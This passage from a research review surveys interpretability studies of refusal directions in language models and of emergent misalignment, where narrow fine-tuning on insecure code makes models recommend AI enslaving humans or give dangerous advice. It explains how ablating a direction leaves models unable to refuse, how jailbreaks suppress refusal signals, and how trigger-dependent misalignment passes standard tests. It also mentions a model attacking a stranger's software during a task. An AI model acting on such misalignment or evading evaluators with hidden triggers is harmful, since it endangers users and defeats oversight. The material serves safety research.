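The largest direction responded mainly to harmful subjects and predicted refusal well in later layers. Removing it left the fine-tuned model unable to refuse. The smaller directions responded to features of the jailbreaks. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional" and weakened the largest direction in later layers. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, and strengthened the largest direction. A third responded to a pattern typical of one automated attack. When it was removed, the model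 stopped refusing that attack but still refused others.

These results suggest that several features contribute to one main refusal signal. The number of directions a researcher finds may therefore depend on the layer. When the model learned from sample refusals, one direction was enough to describe the resulting change in the first ten layers, more were needed up to about the 20th, and one was enough again at the last layer. When it learned from preferences between pairs of answers, the number kept rising through the last layer. The training method thus also affects whether refusal ends up in a single direction.

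The method can detect only what fine-tuning changed. If the model could already recognise toxic content, that ability would not appear among the directions. The training data also consisted largely of jailbreaks, which may explain why the smaller directions correspond to jailbreak techniques rather than to domains such as fraud or privacy.

### Recognising harm and refusing to help

A model could recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether versions of Llama and Qwen represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Chat software adds a few tokens after the user's instruction, so they compared activations at the end of the instruction with those at the end of the whole prompt. At each position, they computed one average for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless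 requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused.

| | Closer at the end of the instruction | Closer at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request, answered** | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| **Harmless request, refused** | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

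Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the instruction reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt reflected whether the model would refuse. They computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone couldn't tell the two apart. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. When the request was to make a cake, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". When the request was to make a bomb,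 steering along the refusal direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to make the model produce words of refusal whatever the question.

The test depends partly on the prescribed answers, because "No" is also a natural way to refuse. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of its authors said that the results were mixed without them. When steered along the refusal direction, the model sometimes declined to help instead of answering the question. This is consistent with the direction promoting refusal, but it makes the model's assessment of harm harder to measure.

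*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do. This resembles the imagined Model C, which had a single refusal direction but an uneven safety profile.

The separation could be useful for defence. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong, so a monitor that reads it can catch requests that the model fails to refuse. On Qwen2, such a monitor correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The harmfulness signal also changed little when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

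*HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that a strong harmfulness signal should also produce a strong refusal signal. The paper reports that this improved safety without reducing general ability. Coupling should help most when the harmfulness signal is strong but the model still fails to refuse. It can help less with requests that barely activate the harmfulness direction, and the paper reports that jailbreaks can suppress both signals before the model starts its answer.

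### Several boundaries around safe answers

If kinds of harm have different directions, one threshold may not be enough to separate safe activations from unsafe ones. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, represent the safe region as a polytope, a shape with several flat sides, or facets. Each facet k is a constraint

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ

where f is a list of features computed from an activation, φₖ is a direction and ξₖ is a limit. An activation is safe only if it satisfies every constraint.

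Suppose there are two features, fraud and violence, each with a limit of 3. Then (4, 0) and (0, 4) are unsafe, while (2, 2) is safe. No threshold along a single direction can separate the unsafe points from the safe one. The point (2, 2) is midway between the unsafe points, so its component along any direction is the average of theirs. If both unsafe points are over a threshold, the safe point is over it too.

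Chen and colleagues trained the constraints on examples labelled only safe or unsafe, but some facets specialised in particular harms. One responded mainly to bullying, another to sexual content and a third to kidnapping. This specialisation was partly due to an extra component designed to separate features. Without it, many facets responded to several kinds of harm.

The extra facets also improved accuracy less than their specialisation might suggest. In Ministral-8B, the model that improved most, one facet classified 76.8% of examples correctly and 40 facets 82.5%. A single boundary therefore accounted for much of the accuracy, and many of the other facets were rarely active.

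More facets helped against attacks, but the gains levelled off at about 20 facets for Llama 2 and 30 for the other two models. When the researchers steered Llama 2's activations back into the safe region, the average success rate of nine attacks fell from 12.92% to 0.26%, and the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. For Ministral, the success rate fell from 55.77% to 3.25%, but the steering sometimes made its answers incoherent, so some of that fall may come from answers that were harmless only because they made no sense.

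*Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) goes further and reports a separate direction for each of 55 kinds of harm. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, for each kind and found high accuracy almost throughout the network. But each probe learned from only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can nearly always separate two groups that small, even if the prompts are grouped at random. High accuracy on unfamiliar prompts would show that a probe had learned something general, but what it learned could still be the vocabulary of the subject.

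### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues compared eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concern safety or content policy, including refusals of requests for help with crimes, for hate speech and for advice that calls for a qualified professional. Four concern requests that are incomplete, are impossible to settle, exceed the model's abilities or assume it is human. The last is over-refusal of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

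The researchers computed a direction for each kind of refusal. In Gemma, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. The safety directions were generally closer to one another than to the directions for refusals due to missing information or ability.

These cosines are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they appear, because ten of the eleven directions were computed using the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the average activations for two kinds of refusal are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the harmless average is (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the harmless average gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5. The two refusal averages are orthogonal, so this similarity comes entirely from the harmless prompts.

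Interventions are more informative. The table shows refusal rates when the researchers steered the models towards refusal along five of the eleven directions. Each cell lists the rate for harmful prompts, then the rate for harmless ones. Without steering, every rate would be 50%.

| Source of the direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Help with crimes** | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
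| **Professional advice** | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| **Treating the model as human** | 100%, 97% | 88%, 85% | 96%, 100% |
| **Questions impossible to settle** | 96%, 93% | 97%, 93% | 97%, 90% |
| **Incomplete requests** | 92%, 94% | 65%, 70% | 50%, 47% |

Most of the directions had nearly the same effect. They made the models refuse almost everything, without making them better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. However, refusal rates near 100% leave little room for differences to appear. At lower strengths the directions still behaved similarly, though the four unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests is a clear exception in Qwen, where it barely changed the refusal rate for either harmful or harmless prompts.

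The wording of the refusals differed much more. Steering along the direction for treating the model as human produced refusals that emphasized that the model was not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and several safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

Ablation also revealed differences that steering had hidden. After the researchers removed the safety direction, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in the four categories unrelated to safety. Refusal in those categories must therefore depend partly on something other than the safety direction. Some of the fall in safety refusals was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen harmful prompts that the models originally refused.

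Removing a direction computed from all eleven kinds together had a much broader effect. On a common set of prompts that the models had refused, it stopped 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model, while removing the safety direction alone stopped only 2% to 14%. The safety direction's effect here is surprisingly small if safety refusals had largely disappeared in the other test, so it seems to depend heavily on the prompts. The broad effect of the combined direction is better evidence that the eleven kinds share a mechanism.

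### How distinct directions can act as one control

Simple geometry shows how different directions can have nearly the same effect. If eleven directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5 between every two, the dot product of each direction with their sum is 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6. Adding these eleven dot products gives the squared length of the sum, 11 × 6 = 66, so its length is √66, or about 8.12. The mean points the same way as the sum, so each direction has a cosine of 6 / 8.12 = 0.74 with both.

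Any two of the directions are 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5), but each is 42 degrees from their mean. If refusal depended only on the component along the mean, steering along any one of them would have 74% of the effect of steering along the mean. Increasing the steering strength by about a third would make up the difference. If the pairwise cosines were 0.4 or 0.6, the effect would be 67% or 80%, respectively.

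Removing a direction is less effective. Suppose an activation of length 1 points along the direction for incomplete requests and has a component of 0.74 along the mean. Removing the safety direction reduces this component to 0.37, so half of the shared signal remains. A researcher could therefore find that adding any one of the directions causes refusal, but that removing any one of them doesn't stop all refusals.

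The geometry may also explain the differences in wording. Subtracting each direction's component along the mean leaves a remainder of length 0.67. Any two remainders have a cosine of only −0.1, so they push the activation in nearly perpendicular directions. The shared component along the mean could determine whether the model refuses, and the remainder could affect what it says when it does.

This calculation is a simplified illustration. In real networks, cosines vary from pair to pair, and later layers do not respond in proportion to a change. The calculation shows that one control could produce the steering results, but researchers need other evidence to establish that it does.

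Joad and colleagues looked for that evidence with sparse autoencoders in Gemma and Llama. They found a small core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features that each appeared in only one or a few kinds. Features in the core responded to harmful requests and prohibited content, for example, while some in the tail were associated with legal disclaimers or replies such as "I don't understand". When they rebuilt each refusal direction from its leading features, the result usually had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original.

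The shared core may be less uniform than it sounds. A language model that helped label the features described some of them in terms of harm on one dataset and a model's limitations on another. These features might respond to anything that calls for a refusal, or each might mix several meanings. The researchers also read activations just before the answer began, which may already reflect a decision to refuse. Activations from earlier in the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness represented, might have less in common.

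### Effects on one category at a time

If refusal has category-specific parts, changing one part should affect its category more than others. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B with requests for harmful content and questions about the model's hidden instructions, both of which it refuses. The directions for the two kinds of prompt had a cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees.

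Removing features associated with harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about the instructions at 100%. Removing features associated with those questions cut refusals of them from 100% to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95%. Removing random features changed neither rate.

The second result is weaker than it looks. By a judge model's ratings, the answers had mostly changed from formal refusals to evasions, and they revealed only slightly more about the tested model's instructions. The researchers can't rule out chance as the cause of this small rise in compliance. Each evaluation category had only 10 to 20 prompts, so the percentages are imprecise.

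In another experiment, the researchers added the harmful-content direction while the model was declining to discuss its instructions. The model generally kept refusing, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "dangerous" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was at most 2.16. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. This is stronger evidence than Joad and colleagues' examples that directions affect the wording of refusals, because the researchers counted the words and compared the results with random directions.

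Khindkar and Povarova think the two kinds of refusal probably have separate circuits, because the effects of the two sets of features differ across layers. But near the end of the network, removing the harmful-content features also weakened refusals to discuss the instructions. Separate detectors feeding a shared final stage, as the shared-core account suggests, would produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't clearly favour separate circuits.

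### Safety features in different languages

Similarly, a model might have one mechanism for refusal but recognise harm differently in each language. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) describe earlier work by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues in which a refusal direction computed from English prompts also worked in other languages. Their own study used sparse autoencoders to look for features that predicted harmful or harmless answers in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in eight languages.

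Languages shared relatively few of these features in the early layers. In Llama and Gemma, sharing was greatest in the middle layers, although the features predicted safety best near the end of the network. English shared the least with other languages in the late layers of all three models. Safety trained in English may therefore not transfer reliably to other languages, though a shared refusal direction could still carry some of it over.

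In Llama and Qwen, safety features near the end of the network also overlapped substantially with features that represent the language of the prompt. When the researchers removed features associated with harmful answers in Hindi, all three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their answers in Hindi. Gemma, which had little overlap, kept answering in Hindi. Models of similar size therefore differ in how well safety can be separated from other abilities. The study used only the five leading features of each kind at each layer, so it may have missed some features that languages share.

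### Danger or the form of a prompt

All these directions might track the wording of a prompt rather than its harmfulness, since harmful test prompts often share phrases such as "Write a tutorial on how to" that may be rarer in harmless ones.

There is good evidence that a prompt's form affects measurements of its harmfulness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of 75 training runs, computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction, as Zhao and colleagues had. In 71 of the runs, the identity of that token explained how strongly prompts registered along the direction. If most harmful prompts ended with a full stop and most harmless ones with a question mark, for example, the direction could separate them by punctuation alone.

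After the researchers adjusted for the last token, the readings of two models trained in the same way still had an average correlation of 0.74 across prompts, similar to the figures for the refusal direction (0.73 to 0.80). Something besides the last token therefore made the readings similar, though it could be another feature of the prompts' wording.

In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace tested directions for different kinds of harm at different stages of training Olmo 3 7B. Directions for violence and privacy separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly even before training, when the network had learned nothing about either subject. An untrained network still gives different words different activations, so a difference in vocabulary is enough to separate the prompts.

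The researchers then rewrote the prompts to share fewer words with the prompts used to compute the directions. Early in training, the chance that a direction ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one fell from about 90% to between 60% and 80% for some kinds of harm. The directions for violence and privacy still ranked prompts almost perfectly before training, so *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* concludes that some cue unrelated to meaning must have remained. Finding a separate direction for each kind of harm is therefore weak evidence that the model represents each kind separately.

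The objection is less convincing for refusal. Harmful requests that a model answers probably resemble other harmful requests in form, but Zhao and colleagues found that the activations for these requests at the end of the prompt are closer to those for harmless requests that the model answers. Form alone doesn't explain this, and it doesn't easily explain why adding a direction would make a model call yoga dangerous or say that baking a cake could cause harm.

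A direct test would vary a prompt's danger and its grammatical form separately. An experimenter could write the commands "Explain how to poison a well" and "Explain how to dig a well", then turn both into statements about people who do these things. Suppose the commands had readings of 8 and 7 along a direction, and the statements had readings of 2 and 1. Changing the form would then shift the reading by 6, while changing the danger would shift it by only 1. The direction would be a poor detector of harm, even if it perfectly separated an ordinary set of test prompts.

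### How far the results reach

Nearly all the models in these experiments have fewer than 15 billion weights. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion, but they warn that their result may not hold for larger models or for the best proprietary ones. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion weights or more, where extra circuits might let different kinds of refusal operate more independently.

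Among the Qwen 2.5 models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested, larger ones supported refusal cones with more dimensions. The 14-billion-weight model's activations contain 5,120 numbers, compared with 1,536 for the 1.5-billion-weight model, so it may have more room for distinct directions. If the trend continued, a much larger model could have many ways to produce a refusal, and removing any one of them might have less effect.

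Differences in training could matter as much as model size. Khindkar and Povarova describe work by Alagharu and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to use a different marker for each category of refusal and then found a separable direction for each. Training that couples harmfulness to refusal would change the arrangement of directions in another way. The number of refusal directions therefore depends partly on how developers train a model, and two models with similar refusal rates could have different numbers of them.

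Only the companies that make Claude, GPT and Gemini models can inspect their activations. Even with access, outside researchers would have to adapt the experiments to models that reason before answering. The studies above mostly read activations around the end of the prompt, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it refuses, and the decision could form anywhere among them.

The experiments also consist almost entirely of single requests. Claude Mythos 5 was in the middle of a long task when it attacked a stranger's software project, and nobody had just asked it to do something harmful. A direction that controls how a model responds to harmful requests might not have affected that attack.

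## Whether there is one general direction of misalignment

Refusal directions concern how a model responds to harmful requests. A model can also behave badly when nobody has asked for anything harmful, for example by deceiving a user or recommending violence in reply to a casual remark. If one direction controlled all such behavior, safety would be closer to a single quantity than the refusal experiments suggest.

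Jan Betley's group found the best-known evidence for a general direction of misalignment by accident. For another project, the group had trained some models to write insecure code. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, Betley recalls that the models rated themselves much lower than expected when asked whether they were aligned with human values. The researchers then tested whether the models actually behaved worse.

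### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a request for simple Python code with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it thought about humans and AI. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans, others praised Nazis, and others gave dangerous medical advice. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour of this kind that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data.

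The group varied the training data to find the cause. Evans (2025), one of the researchers, describes the results in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaw undisclosed | Some |
| Secure code | None |
| Insecure code that the user asked for, with a reason | Almost none |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Almost none |
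| Number sequences from a model told to be evil | Some, if the question resembles the training format |
| Insecure code only when a trigger is present | Some, but only with the trigger |

Training on flawed code isn't enough to produce the effect, since the same kind of code did little when the user in the training examples had asked for it. Code isn't necessary either, because training on number sequences that included numbers such as 666 and 911 also produced the effect. The version with a trigger would pass tests run by anyone who didn't know the trigger.

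The experiment that started the talk of a general direction of misalignment also showed that malice and compliance with harmful requests can occur separately. The models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but they gave ordinary answers to neutral questions. The insecure-code model mostly refused harmful requests, yet it gave malicious answers to neutral questions. If one quantity controlled both kinds of behaviour, they should have worsened together.

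### The case for a single vector

Training a model against secure code also damaged its respect for human life, though the two have little in common except that people approve of both. This suggests that a model represents good and bad conduct as one thing. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI, wrote that good things might be getting tangled up in a "central preference vector", and called this possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. Aaronson, in *The Evil Vector*, compared the fine-tuning to grabbing a single vector that runs from good to evil. If they are right, teaching a model to behave well in one domain should improve its behaviour in others.

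Both treated the result as a surprise, and so did the researchers Betley's group surveyed before publication. But the website of a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describes the experimental result suggesting that good behaviors correlate as only a minor positive update. It says that the direction may only approximate real goodness, and that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. Evans told 80,000 Hours that researchers can get a "knob" for increasing or decreasing evil, but he also called evil complicated and multifaceted.

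A rival explanation is that the fine-tuning reversed the model's earlier safety training. But base models, which have had only pretraining, have no safety training to reverse, and Betley and colleagues found the effect in them too. After training on insecure code, the probability of a misaligned answer was about 58% when the training data labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", but under 6% when the labels were "User_1" and "User_2", so the effect was much stronger when the code appeared to come from an assistant. With secure code, the probability was below 3% under either pair of labels.

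These experiments show that the damage spreads, but they can't show that it spreads through a single direction, because fine-tuning might alter many separate mechanisms at once.

### Features for bad characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on incorrect answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare its activations before and after. From the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, they kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly when used for steering.

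The strongest of the ten features responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one, whether they were trained on code or advice.

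Wang and colleagues suggest that a network learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. In their account, bad advice is more likely to come from a villain, so training on it strengthens the features that represent villains, and villains behave badly on every subject. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found support for this in four open-weight models. Steering aligned models with a single feature made up to 62% of their answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

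However, the ten features are not a single direction, and they had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce such errors. The directions of the four leading features were much more similar to each other than random directions would be, but they were not equivalent.

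Fine-tuning can also misalign a model by weakening useful features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features at the other end of the ranking, whose activity had dropped, and found that reactivating several of them could restore good behaviour.

### Evidence from several kinds of training data

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues computed the difference between average activations for misaligned and aligned answers in models trained on different harmful datasets. The resulting directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Steering along such a direction could induce misalignment, and removing it could reduce misalignment.

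The similarity extends to attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards misalignment. The same three heads were in the top five for all three versions.

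They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports, while replacing random heads had little effect. For medicine, they fell less, from 38.9% to 22.9%, and replacing random heads also lowered the rate, to 33.5%. Some misalignment remained in all three versions, so these heads are only part of the cause. The test used only nine prompts.

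All three of those datasets consist of advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) also included code and looked for the shared structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B processed the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of them as carefully cautious. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description.

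Nadaf used these differences to compute a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains. The average overlap between domains was 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random subspaces would score about 0.0008. Comparable subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, so high overlap isn't specific to misconduct. But about 82% of the structure that the domains shared lay outside the corresponding structure for style.

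Adding the shared subspace to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, so it is sufficient in the sense used earlier. The evidence that it is necessary is weaker. Removing it throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace had no effect. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. The misaligned answers might therefore have disappeared because the model had no bad behaviour to generalise from, rather than because the intervention blocked a separate mechanism for generalising it.

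Two smaller results also link code to other misconduct. Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the directions that an aligned model uses when producing insecure code and toxic text. The leading direction for toxic text was very similar to the second direction for code, but not to the first. According to *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, steering vectors for harmful code make a model's answers much more harmful in general, while a vector that only suppresses refusal has a much smaller effect.

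### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

A model could satisfy the insecure-code training by behaving badly only when it writes code, but it usually starts behaving badly more broadly. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), by Soligo's group, examines why. The group trained models that learned only the narrow behaviour, by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, and compared this solution with the general one. The general solution fitted the training data better and held up better when the researchers perturbed it. Its direction also had more influence on how the model processed ordinary pretraining text.

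A general solution can be more efficient than a narrow one. Suppose training can adjust two weights, g and c. Each unit of g shifts the model's conduct by 3 points in every domain, and each unit of c shifts it by 1 point in coding alone. To shift coding by 10 points, training could set c to 10 and leave g at zero, or it could set g to 3 and c to 1. The second change is much smaller, with a length of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, instead of 10, but it also shifts every other domain by 9 points. Ordinary gradient-based training makes the second change because g affects the coding examples three times as much as c does.

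Evans points out that nothing in the data opposes the spread of bad behaviour to other domains, because every example rewards bad behaviour and none rewards good behaviour elsewhere. The penalty discourages that spread. The narrow training succeeded, which means that a model can behave badly in one domain and well in others, though training seldom produces this result without added pressure.

### Directions that do not transfer

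Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the general direction is less general than it seems. They extracted misalignment directions the same way Soligo's group had, but from a wider range of datasets. One dataset consisted of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also reformatted some datasets, so that a medical question became a request for a function that returned the same bad advice. The table gives the average cosine similarity across layers.

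| Model | Datasets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| **Olmo** | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| **Olmo** | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| **Olmo** | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| **Qwen** | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| **Qwen** | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| **Qwen** | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

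Format mattered more than subject. Medical advice was closer to unpopular tastes in music than to the same medical advice written as code. Rewriting the data in another format cut the rate of emergent misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

Li and colleagues then tried ablation on the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised them to 15.28%. A defence that assumes there is a single misalignment direction and removes it could therefore make a model worse if the direction came from the wrong training data. The main comparison doesn't include a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the rise is specific to the insecure-code direction.

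### Shared within a family of data

Sorting the datasets by format resolves much of the apparent conflict. Soligo's group found cosines above 0.8 among datasets of advice, and Li and colleagues found nearly the same. The low cosines all involve code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separates the subject of the training data from the task, and reports a similar pattern in behaviour. Misalignment spread fairly evenly across subjects but less evenly across tasks. For example, when tutoring in other subjects, a model trained on bad tutoring behaved much worse than one trained on bad critiques.

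Studies still disagree about insecure code. Nadaf found that code shared a subspace with the other domains, and the toxic persona feature was active in OpenAI's code model. But Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between code and medical advice. Differences in method could explain this. A single feature or a chosen subspace can isolate what two models have in common, while a difference between averages includes everything that distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones.

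The content of those answers does vary. Wang and colleagues observed that models trained on code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. In a hypothetical example, three coordinates represent general malice, harmful advice and desire for control, and the directions are (1, 2, 0) for medical advice and (1, 0, 2) for code. Both directions contain the same amount of general malice, but their cosine is only 0.2 because their other components don't overlap. Two advice datasets that both had the direction (1, 2, 0) would have a cosine of 1, although general malice makes up only a fifth of that direction's squared length. The cosine is therefore an unreliable measure of how much general malice two directions share.

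This can't explain why removing the code direction made the medical model worse. In the example, removing that direction would slightly reduce general malice and leave harmful advice unchanged. Either the real direction also contained something that restrained the medical model, perhaps like the helpful features that OpenAI found, or the ablation damaged the model in some other way.

The evidence for a common direction is therefore good across datasets of advice, but mixed between advice and code. A better test would isolate the component that several datasets share and remove it from advice-trained and code-trained versions of the same model. If this reduced misalignment in both versions more than removing random directions did, the general direction would not be specific to one data format.

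### Distance from the training data

Even if there is one general direction, some prompts might activate it strongly and others hardly at all. Li and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model on 822 real user prompts that a malicious assistant could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They used the original model's activations to measure each prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data, defined as 1 minus the cosine between the prompt's activations and the average for the training prompts. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

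The fine-tuned models gave less evil answers to prompts further from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were, which compares only the order of the prompts, averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. The distances come from the original model, so a developer could compute them before training and predict which prompts would draw the most evil answers.

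The figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, and reported the best-performing layer for each model. Averaging removes most of the scatter. If that scatter is random, a correlation of −0.73 across groups of 20 could correspond to only about −0.23 across single prompts. For the three advice datasets, more open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so open-endedness might explain part of the relation. It doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where the researchers found no such tendency.

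Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues give independent support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between prompts using activations from before the harmful fine-tuning. Their prediction used 150 random directions instead of one distance, so it could draw on much more information.

Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment can't be a switch to a general evil persona, because when they instructed the original models to be evil, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08. But an instruction applies to every prompt in a conversation, whereas fine-tuning ties bad behaviour to particular examples. The bad behaviour they produce could therefore spread differently and still act through the same features, much as different requests share one refusal direction in the imagined Model C.

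The effects of small changes in wording are harder to predict. Adding random tokens to the end of a question sometimes changed the evilness score greatly, and neither distance nor the misalignment direction predicted these changes reliably. Predicting them moderately well required fitting a separate direction for each fine-tuned model.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

Developers may hide emergent misalignment when they try to remove it. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misaligned answers from the insecure-code model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained similar models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models passed the usual tests but could still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original training data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

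Mixing harmful data with harmless data had the same result. When a fifth of the training examples were insecure code and the rest ordinary chat, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was told to format them as code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

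Nobody planted these cues as triggers. They became triggers because they marked the contexts in which bad behaviour fitted the training data. The finding also changes how one of the original controls should be interpreted. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for education, and it became misaligned when a test question mentioned an educational purpose, so the stated good purpose had made the misalignment conditional but had not prevented it.

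Conditional misalignment could come from a general direction that only some prompts activate. It is much less compatible with Aaronson's slider, because moving the slider towards good should improve the model's conduct in every context. Dubiński and colleagues describe the models as having different personas for different contexts.

### Removing refusal in one domain

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal in one domain without teaching a model to give bad advice. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral and Qwen models with about 7 billion weights to stop refusing requests about either cybersecurity or a category called "safety". They tracked refusals in seven domains, including bias, privacy and medical or legal advice.

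Refusals also fell in some domains that the training did not target, and removing refusals for safety lowered them elsewhere more than removing refusals for cybersecurity did. This effect tended to be larger where the model represented two domains similarly in its early layers. Adding a small set of examples from the affected domains to the training could largely restore the lost refusals.

This spread is uneven, as we would expect from the distance result, and developers can limit it. But the study measured refusals, and Betley's group had found that models trained to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly malicious. The study is therefore better evidence that refusals in different domains are connected than that refusal and malice share a direction.

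### How questions and judges change the rates

The commonly cited 20% rate of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o comes from eight selected questions. Nadaf points out that the rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions that Betley's group had fixed in advance. Usually, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence rule keeps gibberish from counting as misaligned, but it also discards answers from models that the training has confused.

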